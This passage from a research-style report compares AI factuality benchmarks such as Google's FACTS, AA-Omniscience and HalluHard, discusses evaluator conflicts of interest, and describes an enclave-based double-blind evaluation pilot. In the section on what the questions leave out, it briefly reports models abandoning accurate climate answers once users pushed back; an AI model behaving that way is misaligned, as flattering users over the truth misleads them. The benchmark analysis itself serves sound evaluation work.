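Google's older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 7.5 points ahead of GPT-5 on FACTS Parametric but slightly behind it on AA-Omniscience. The FACTS questions may slightly favour Google. The AA-Omniscience questions, which GPT-5 wrote, may also favour OpenAI, although this wouldn't explain why Grok 4 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro as well. The topics probably matter too, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat GPT-5 on SimpleQA, OpenAI's own test of obscure facts.

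The disagreement about Anthropic is larger. Claude 4.1 Opus trailed GPT-5 by 22.5 points on FACTS Parametric and by only three on AA-Omniscience. Caution doesn't explain this, because Claude declined 30% of the questions on FACTS and declined or only partly answered about a third on AA-Omniscience. What changed was how often it was right when it did answer:

| Correct as a share of correct and wrong answers | FACTS Parametric | AA-Omniscience |
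|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 47% | 54% |

Google's FACTS uses questions that interest many users and have answers in Wikipedia. AA-Omniscience covers subjects such as law and software engineering, two of the three fields in which Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index score. Neither choice is wrong, but a company looking for an AI legal assistant would learn little from Claude's rank on FACTS.

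Gemini 3 Pro nearly always guessed on both tests. Its hallucination rate was 88% on AA-Omniscience and, by the same formula, 94% on FACTS Parametric.

That habit erased most of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Claude 4.5 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time. With one point off for each wrong answer, Gemini won by only 13 to 10 on AA-Omniscience. Under the same rule, it leads by 79 points on FACTS Parametric. Part of the difference between the two benchmarks may come from the prompt, because Artificial Analysis tells models that declining is better than a wrong answer, and some models act on that more than others.

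### Who leads a year later

In March 2026, three of Google's Gemini models still held the top places for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 56%, according to Artificial Analysis. By April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had passed it with 57%.

Google's next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, guessed far less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that in September the model had a hallucination rate of 15%, compared with 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Argon answered only 50% of the questions correctly, while Astra answered 63%. Their index scores were almost the same, at 42 and 43.

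Artificial Analysis then revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, adding new ones, and correcting those that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version, 1.1, is from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. These are the leading results on it. "High" and "max" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers, and "about" marks figures calculated from the others.

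| Model and setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro had led by knowing more than its rivals while guessing freely. Carbon leads the index because it rarely guesses.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, moved further towards guessing, with a hallucination rate of 59% at max effort. Only Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

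FACTS ranks models by accuracy. If Carbon now came first on FACTS Parametric, Google's test and the outside test would have different leaders, whereas in 2025 they had the same one. That would be a reason to look again at Google's questions, though the tests' different topics could also explain the change.

The revision shows how much an outsider's choice of questions can matter. The average index fell by two points, but Argon's rose from 42 to 46. Argon's wrong answers dropped from about 7.5% of all questions to about 2%, while GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell only from 51% to 50%.

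Errors in the old answer key could explain the difference. If a model answers only when it is nearly certain, most of its recorded mistakes may be correct answers to questions with a wrong key. Fixing those questions then removes most of its recorded mistakes. A model that often guesses makes so many real mistakes that the same fix hardly changes its error rate. Alternatively, Google may have updated Argon between the two runs.

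Artificial Analysis also published a new sample of questions with version 1.1. It reports that across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The firm chose the sample to match the private set, so the close match isn't evidence that no model had trained on the test. But it gives a baseline for judging any gap between the two sets in later models' scores.

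### The 4.2% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a much lower rate for Carbon than the 11% in the table. Both figures refer to version 1.1, so the revision of the test doesn't explain the gap. The effort setting doesn't seem to explain it either, because Artificial Analysis ranks a model's settings separately and lists nothing between Argon, first at 4%, and Carbon, second at 11%.

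The 4.2% is probably Argon's rate. Voss describes it as the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, and that description fits Argon. Another possibility is that someone confused the hallucination rate with the share of all questions answered wrong, which is about 4.6% for Carbon (11% of the 42% it didn't get right). Either way, Carbon's hallucination rate at high effort is 11%.

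### What the outsiders have at stake

Artificial Analysis doesn't sell a language model, but it has ties to companies that do. In November 2026 it helped Google DeepMind launch Multimodal Knowledge Agent, Google's test of how well models work with complex visual files. Eight days later it reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google's new Gemini 4 Neon had scored 56% on that test, one point behind Claude Fable 5.2.

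The firm also benefits when developers quote it. One of its founders told a conference in June 2026 that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all referred to its results when launching models, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026). The firm tested Argon and Carbon while Google was still offering them only to selected users. An evaluator that depends on developers for early access has more reason to avoid offending any of them than to favour one.

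LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, took venture capital in 2025 and began selling evaluations to model developers. Epoch AI built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Companies that sell training data have a more direct conflict, because they may help train a model and then rank it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that such a company has an incentive to design tests around its clients' strengths. It adds that bias can arise even if everyone acts in good faith, because the people who write the training data may later prefer models that answer as they would.

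To show this, the two researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand in for the staff of two data companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' responses to 805 new queries. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude chose that copy 39% of the time.

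The 12-point gap is in the expected direction, but the experiment can't show which judge was less accurate. It also measured preferences between whole responses, whereas a test with short answers and a fixed key depends much less on taste. Even with such a test, a data seller could still train a client's model on the topics it plans to test. The paper reports no sign of the effect in the actual rankings of Scale AI, its main example.

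Other evaluators also use tests from data sellers. In version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the weight to a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and 5% to one from Surge AI, which, like Scale AI, sells training data. Artificial Analysis's own test, AA-Omniscience, makes up 15%, according to its methodology page.

An evaluator with no stake in who wins can still change a ranking. The log in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* shows that the firm published its results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced new versions of the index on 4 and 7 September. At the end of that month, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were tied at 53. Four weeks later, on version 5, Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. The firm had changed the tests and their weights, though there is no sign that it meant to help OpenAI.

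## Whether a high score means fewer false statements in use

Even a fair, carefully run test is valid only if its score measures what people take it to measure. Many readers will take the FACTS Score as a measure of how often a model's statements are true in use. Google calculates it from how often models give good answers to four kinds of prompt. Those prompts leave out much of what people ask chatbots, and an answer can be bad without being false.

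### A better score can come with more false statements

The FACTS Score treats false, declined and incomplete answers alike. The table uses the detailed results from Cheng and colleagues to show the percentage of responses that contained something false or unsupported. For Grounding, it includes every failure, because the paper doesn't separate unsupported claims from responses that ignored the request.

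| Model | FACTS Score | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Grounding | Average false or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 22.2 | 11.8 | 42.7 | 31.0 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 23.5 | 41.2 | 25.8 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 13.2 | 35.3 | 30.4 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 55.5 | 9.9 | 48.9 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 64.3 | 18.5 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
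| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 25.7 |

GPT-5 mini ranked 12th of 15 models by FACTS Score, but it had the lowest average rate of false or unsupported responses here, although its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is small enough to be chance. Its rate is low largely because it declined two thirds of the recall questions, which makes it less useful but not less truthful. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.5 points higher than GPT-5 mini on FACTS, yet it gave false or unsupported responses about one and a half times as often.

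These are also percentages of responses, not of individual claims. If each claim in a ten-claim answer has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the answer has about a 60% chance of containing no errors. A test that fails a response for one false claim will therefore give a much higher error rate than a test that scores each claim separately.

### One average, opposite profiles

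OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus have almost the same FACTS Score, 52.0 and 51.3, but o3 scores 26.5 points higher on recalling facts, and Claude scores 25.9 points higher on sticking to a document. The average is therefore almost no help in choosing between them for a particular job.

The average can also hide a step backwards. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.2 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Parametric and 19.9 points higher on Search, but it fell from 74.2 to 69.0 on Grounding. Suppose a firm uses a model only to answer questions about documents and to search the web. The older model would fail less often if documents made up more than about 79% of the work, because

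19.9 / (19.9 + 5.2) = 0.79.

If the true gap on Grounding is about 14 points, as the judges' error rates suggest, the threshold falls to about 59%.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a check from psychological testing to AI. If several benchmarks measure one ability, models' scores on them should rise and fall together. Scores on the four parts of FACTS mostly don't. Across the 15 models, the correlation is 0.53 between Parametric and Multimodal and 0.50 between Parametric and Search, but only 0.18 between Grounding and Search and 0.08 between Multimodal and Search. With 15 models, any correlation below about 0.51 could easily be due to chance. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation between Parametric and Search drops to 0.27.

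This means there is little sign of a single underlying "factuality" for the average to measure. That isn't a fault in the four parts. Google chose them because they need different abilities, and Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at them separately.

### What the questions leave out

Google wanted answers that stay correct, so Parametric could include the question of who was US president in 1995 but not who is president now. For Search, three annotators had to agree that an answer was unlikely to change within five years. OpenAI also required stable answers for SimpleQA, and the same rule applies to SimpleQA Verified. The rule keeps the answer key accurate, but it excludes questions about current laws, prices and deadlines.

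Cheng and colleagues name fast-changing information as a gap themselves. They also list video and the use of tools such as knowledge bases.

Both benchmarks use standalone prompts, so neither tests how a model responds when a user disagrees with it. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. A model could do this often and still get a perfect score on SimpleQA Verified.

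Specialist work is mostly missing too. Many of the Grounding documents come from law, medicine and finance, but the prompts exclude expert questions, and Parametric covers only facts found in Wikipedia. Parametric also leaves out yes-or-no questions because a model could guess the answer, but many questions that matter to people have this form, such as whether they can still register to vote.

The benchmarks also don't measure whether a model gives the same answer twice. Each Parametric result comes from grading a single response three times. Suppose one model always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right, while another has a 90% chance of getting any question right each time it is asked. Both score about 90%. If a user asks the second model the same question on seven days, it has only a 48% chance of being right every time. The user may notice that its answers differ, but would get no such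 warning from the first model, which repeats its mistakes. Google's later Humanity's First Exam requires repeated success, but it mostly tests how well models read images.

### HalluHard: follow-up questions in law, medicine and coding

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), by a team from universities and research institutes in Switzerland and Germany, tests some of these gaps. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on coding. One legal question asks whether a witness may repeat an accused man's remark that he was about to visit his mother in a distant city. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns.

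Outside coding, the model must cite a source for each factual claim. A judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then looks for the source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. For example, the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge failed because the cited paper exists but requires answers that don't change. For coding, the judge fails a whole response if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

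To save money, the researchers used only 100 of the opening questions in each of the three citation fields and checked up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 coding questions. The table compares the HalluHard results without web search to the FACTS scores. Higher numbers are better on FACTS but worse on HalluHard.

| Model | FACTS Score | FACTS Parametric | HalluHard failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
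| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76.4 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 55.8 | 71.8 (64.8 with thinking on) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 30.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.1 | 29.0 | 65.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude 4.5 Opus by 46 points on Parametric, but the two are almost level on HalluHard. Most of the small HalluHard gap comes from coding, which FACTS doesn't test. In law, medicine and research, they average 72.0% and 71.5%.

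Fan and colleagues suggest that recall of short facts helps so little here because the titles of papers and the names of functions appear all over the web, while what a paper found or how a function behaves often appears only in the full source. A model that has learned thousands of facts from Wikipedia may still not know what a particular medical guideline recommends.

A true claim fails if the model attaches the wrong source, and citing sources from memory is unusually hard, so a 60% failure rate doesn't mean that 60% of what these models tell people is false. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with people 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two people agreed with each other 93% of the time. That check covered only about 120 claims, all from the research questions.

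Web search cut the average failure rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking on. The rate rose in two cases, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 in law and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Claude in coding. The margins of error are at least 3.5 and 5 points, so both increases could be chance and don't show that search made the models worse. Fan and colleagues couldn't test Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

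Search mostly solved the problem of invented sources. On the research questions, it reduced the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. A user who checks only that a cited paper exists would miss most of these failures. By contrast, GPT-5 with thinking and web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, which requires only short answers.

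In the three fields with citations, failure rates rose in later turns of a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In coding, the failure rate fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### Full Fact: the same questions every day

HalluHard's research papers and medical guidelines date from 2023 or earlier, so it does little to test how models handle changing facts. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, covers these in its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. For the benchmark's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. They tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full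 Fact benchmark finds*.

The questions range from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact grades the answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation. SimpleQA Verified measures only factuality.

Models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented old information as current or missed a change in policy, and a few answers were clearly inconsistent. Several models gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. Such an answer can be right for most users but wrong for someone in Scotland, and a benchmark with a single correct answer per question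 cannot record that.

Chatbots did worse in an earlier trial by the charity. Full Fact (2026) asked them about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation even after Full Fact had published its own fact checks. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in that trial. New fakes are probably harder for chatbots than long-running political questions because there is less reliable text about them to learn from or find.

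Full Fact asks each model the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. That produces 1,540 answers per model, which is plenty for spotting answers that change from day to day, but 22 questions are too few for ranking models by accuracy. If a model gets 18 of them right, its accuracy on similar questions could be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. Google's FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions, so it ranks models much more precisely, but on a narrower skill.

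### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Voting rules make a demanding test because they differ between American states, and often between counties, and change from one election to the next, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out. A nonprofit ran the largest test before the November election, and its results appear in Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven AI services. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

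In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote got a stated fact wrong or gave outdated information. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. FACTS and SimpleQA Verified don't weight mistakes by their consequences, so naming the wrong harmonica player lowers a model's score as much as any other mistake.

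Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven services gave the same number of answers, the other four were wrong or outdated about 7% of the time on average. Three of those four belong to Google, so Google's products probably did well.

Claude's poor performance was hard to predict from the FACTS Search results, in which Claude 4.5 Opus gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5. The comparison is loose because the chatbots used newer models and their own search tools and settings. For the same reason, a buyer can't assume that a model's benchmark score applies to the product built on it.

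When the researchers asked the voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% when they asked the same questions in English.

Other election tests found very different failure rates, largely because they counted different things. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a Forum AI study that asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on another study that also counted incomplete answers.

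| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, all questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, how to vote | A stated fact that was wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Study reported by Nix | An incomplete or outdated answer | Nearly a third |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
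| Forum AI, elections | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The questions and chatbots also differed, so the table can't show how much of the spread comes from the definitions. But omissions clearly matter. The States United Democracy Center found that chatbots' answers about voting were technically accurate but often incomplete, for example because they didn't direct voters to official sources.

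### Most benchmarks have similar problems

Like many benchmarks, FACTS measures less than its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of ideas like "harmlessness" often are. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

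The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so its percentages don't describe developers' own tests, but its checklist can still be applied to FACTS. Google does better than most on statistics because it publishes confidence intervals. It also defines each of the four parts and scores them separately, as the review recommends. But Cheng and colleagues don't compare FACTS scores with error rates in ordinary use, and that comparison is the evidence a buyer needs most.

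### What a buyer or regulator can infer

A large lead on one part of FACTS is good evidence about similar tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's 20.6-point lead over GPT-5 on Parametric supports the claim that it could recall more well-documented facts in late 2025, and results from AA-Omniscience, an outside test, also support that claim. The lead doesn't support the claim that Gemini 3 Pro was more reliable on medical guidelines, on this year's voting rules or in the third turn of a conversation.

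A buyer can't use the FACTS Score to estimate how many false statements a model will make, or to conclude that a new version is better than the old one for every job. A difference of a few points between two models is almost no help in predicting which will make fewer mistakes in a particular office.

If a regulator set a legal minimum score, false statements could become more common. With a minimum of 50, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass and GPT-5 mini would fail, although Flash gave many more false or unsupported responses on the same benchmark. A limit on wrong answers would avoid this, but a developer could meet it with a model that declined to answer nearly every question. The regulator would also have to set a minimum for useful answers and choose questions from the field it regulates.

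The score is most useful to a buyer for drawing up a shortlist. After that, a fairly small test on the buyer's own questions can be more informative than a large public one. If one model gets 10% of these questions wrong and another gets 20% wrong, a test of about 200 questions has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

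## What would make a developer's benchmark trustworthy to outsiders

Most people who read the benchmark results published with a new model will never test the models themselves, so they have to rely on the company that produced the results. A developer can reduce that reliance by giving up some control over its benchmark and publishing what outsiders need to check the parts it still controls.

### Eight conditions

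| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The author states its commercial stake and what access its model builders had to the test | A head start that nobody outside knows about |
| The author publishes the scoring rule and weights before anyone has results | Picking the rule that puts its own model first |
| A body that no tested developer controls holds the private questions | Training on the private questions |
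| Outsiders run the models and grade the answers | Poor settings for rivals' models, and misreported scores |
| The judge models come from several makers | A judge favouring its own maker's models |
| The author reports public and private scores separately | Gains from training on the public questions going unnoticed |
| The author corrects errors and replaces old questions | Wrong answer keys and leaked questions deciding the ranking |
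| The author publishes the tests that its model loses | Readers seeing only the wins |

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which models how benchmarks lose their value over time, also stresses open procedures, independence from the tested companies and spending on new questions.

Disclosure takes almost no effort. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark for business AI systems, states that all its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, and that no model vendor gave them free use, discounts or early access. The FACTS paper could include a similar paragraph listing who on the Gemini team saw the questions, and when.

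Publishing the scoring rule in advance is like registering a drug trial. Before testing any models, the author would post a dated document with the rule, the weights and the models it planned to test. It could still change the plan, but everyone would see the change. The document would also reveal that the test existed, so the author couldn't quietly drop it after a bad result.

Outsiders already run some developers' benchmarks. In *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) describes running six open models on an engineering benchmark from Google, using the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial models can be harder to test because several providers' contracts restrict benchmarking, as *IBIB* notes.

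Two of the conditions, private questions and judges from several companies, can conflict. On FACTS Parametric, a panel with judges from OpenAI and xAI would give those companies the private questions and the answer key. Whoever holds the questions could avoid this by running open-weight judges on its own computers, if those judges grade well enough.

A benchmark could also meet all eight conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The eight conditions mostly help answer the second question, and meeting them would not make a test of recall evidence of how well a model gives legal advice.

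### How the double-blind pilot worked

It is hard to keep questions secret from a company whose model has to answer them. Normally the evaluator sends its prompts to the developer's servers and has to trust the developer not to keep them. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but these are among its most valuable secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods neglected the evaluator's need for privacy.

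On 27 August 2026, Google announced a trial of a method meant to protect both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) names four partners: AVERI, an auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI; Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body; MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks; and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests.

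The method uses a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer whose chips encrypt everything it holds in memory. The computer's owner can't read the contents, at least in principle. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the partners' joint technical report, set out the procedure:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and any code for analysing the responses.
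2. One side starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running and checks that this is the software they expected.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides can first exchange dummy versions of the model and prompts.
5. Each side uploads its code and secret material over an encrypted connection.
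6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. When both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier version that the organization tried in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial had no real secrets to protect because it tested GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five rows of a public biology dataset.

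In the 2026 pilot, AVERI tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with prompts from a reserve of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, that no model had processed. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime, and AVERI's staff graded the responses themselves. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore's context. Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

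Trask and colleagues report that the procedure worked, but they give no scores. They put the extra computing overhead below 5%, though that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from measurements in the pilot. The larger burden was the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code. They don't say how many hours or how much money this took.

### What the pilot still leaves to trust

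The enclave ran in Google's own cloud. The partners answer that the encryption happens in the chips, so a cloud provider would need the chip maker's help to break in. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* likewise describes its enclave service, Confidential Space, as protecting data from the cloud provider itself. *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, a review of the same type of Google machine by the security firm CENSUS, provides some outside support. It found that the basic guarantees worked as intended, but also found weaknesses that needed fixing.

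The pilot fell short of its own design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge:

- Google couldn't rebuild the software that runs Gemini from open-source parts without a major engineering effort, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and went ahead.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild an identical copy to confirm that it is what the enclave runs.
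- Google's own service signed and checked the report on the enclave's software, which weakens the claim that Google couldn't cheat alone.

These gaps matter much more for deliberate cheating than for accidents. In an ordinary test, prompts can accidentally end up in a developer's logs and later in its training data. The pilot made that very unlikely. To steal the prompts, someone at Google would have had to hide a leak in the uninspected code or falsify the software report. An evaluator that fears theft by the developer would want to use another company's cloud and an independent verification service.

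The model was also small and old. Flash-Lite is a cheaper, lighter model from the generation before Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released nine months earlier, so "frontier-class" overstates its abilities. It ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. The partners want to extend the method to clusters of chips. Until they do, it won't be much use for the large models that compete for first place on launch day.

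Stella Biderman, an AI researcher, disputed the term "double-blind" because the evaluators knew whose model they were testing. The partners use the term to mean that neither side can see the other's secrets, which differs from its medical sense. Still, AVERI's graders could have judged a response more harshly or leniently because they knew it came from Google. Mixing in responses from other models and removing the labels would make the grading blind in the medical sense too.

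Evaluators also need to know that they are testing the model customers get. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts that Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena that was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the public release. Secret weights make such a switch harder to notice. An evaluator could guard against it by sending some disposable prompts to both the enclave and the commercial service and comparing the responses.

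But the method could help address the private testing of many model versions, which caused the dispute over Chatbot Arena. The evaluator must approve each run in an enclave, so it knows how many versions the developer has tried and could refuse to let the developer publish only the best.

### Access to a model isn't yet evidence about it

Keeping questions secret doesn't make them valid, because a prompt that no developer has seen can still be ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer. This objection doesn't contradict the partners' main claim, which is that the method protects secrets and prevents contamination. But Google also presents the pilot as a way to build trust in benchmarks, which requires questions that are valid as well as secret.

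Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluations useful now that major AI companies have promised evaluators access. The pilot shows the difference between access and evidence, because two outside bodies got access to a commercial model under unusually strict protection, yet without published scores the public learned nothing about how Gemini behaves. To turn access into evidence, evaluators need enough suitable questions, a comparison with other models and the freedom to publish what they find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

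An enclave can hide an outsider's questions from Google, but it can't hide the FACTS questions, because Google wrote them. Running FACTS in enclaves would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from seeing the private half, which would strengthen Google's advantage if it has one. Enclaves would help only if an independent body wrote new questions and tested every company's models on them, including Google's.

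The grading would need protection too. AVERI's staff graded the pilot's responses by hand, but thousands of factual answers need an automated judge. If the evaluators sent questions and reference answers to a commercial judge over the internet, they would expose the data the enclave had protected.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can check a benchmark for wrong answers only if they can see its questions. OpenAI published all of SimpleQA, and Google removed many doubtful questions within a year. Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath private and took about 19 months to address its errors. An internal review found the errors, according to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). Advanced mathematics is harder to check than short factual answers, so secrecy may not be the main reason for the delay. Still, few outsiders could have found the errors sooner.

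*IBIB* calls a private set of test material "unfalsifiable by the reader" and doesn't present its own safeguards as a sufficient answer to that problem.

If a benchmark is half public, outsiders can learn a good deal about the private half from the public one. For errors in the answer key to explain all of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 on FACTS Parametric, about 10% of the key would have to be wrong in Gemini's favour. Suppose the public questions are typical of the whole set and an outsider checks 100 of them at random. The outsider should then find about ten such errors, and the chance of finding none would be

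0.9¹⁰⁰ = 0.00003, or about 0.003%.

A few days' work could therefore rule out the most damaging version of that objection, but it couldn't show which private answers are wrong or whether the author was more careful with the half it published.

A trusted outsider could check a random sample of the private half. If six of 200 questions had wrong reference answers, the error rate across that half would probably be between 1% and 6.5%. The other questions would stay secret, and the author could replace the 200 afterwards.

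*The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends that a benchmark's author keep the questions private but publish its methods, the qualifications of the people who wrote and checked the questions, and its tests for contamination. This makes sense because a developer can't train on a description of how the questions were checked. Fully detailed methods do make it easier to produce similar questions for training, but the author already has those details, so publishing them removes an advantage over rivals.

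Developers who keep test questions private should also give readers useful information in return. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for detecting models that have trained on the public questions. But the leaderboard reports no scores on that set, according to Scale Labs' methodology notes. Readers can't inspect the private questions, and they don't get the comparison between public and private scores that would justify hiding them.

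### Audits, delayed release and shared control

Of these remedies, only an audit could uncover tests that a developer wrote but never released. An auditor with enough access could also read the private questions and check the records of who opened them. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's proposed levels of assurance for AI audits, which run from limited to very high, with more access at each level. Readers would have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about such evaluators' independence. Ties between evaluators and developers can be close, as in the double-blind pilot. Half of the technical report's 30 authors work at Google, including the lead author, who is also at OpenMined, and Google was an early funder of OpenMined.

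Delayed release requires less trust. The author uses a set of private questions for a year, say, then publishes them and switches to new ones. Anyone can then check the old answer key and rerun the models. The author can also publish a hash of the question file on launch day, to show later that it hasn't edited the questions. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. But corrections arrive long after the launch headlines. Authors also have to keep paying for new questions, and *Benchmarking is Broken* warns that benchmarks stagnate once interest fades but still shape what people think of the models.

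Public contests could supply some of those questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google's hackathon for new tasks that today's models fail lasts three weeks. Such a contest is an inexpensive way to collect ideas, but it will also attract ambiguous questions, and someone still has to check the submissions.

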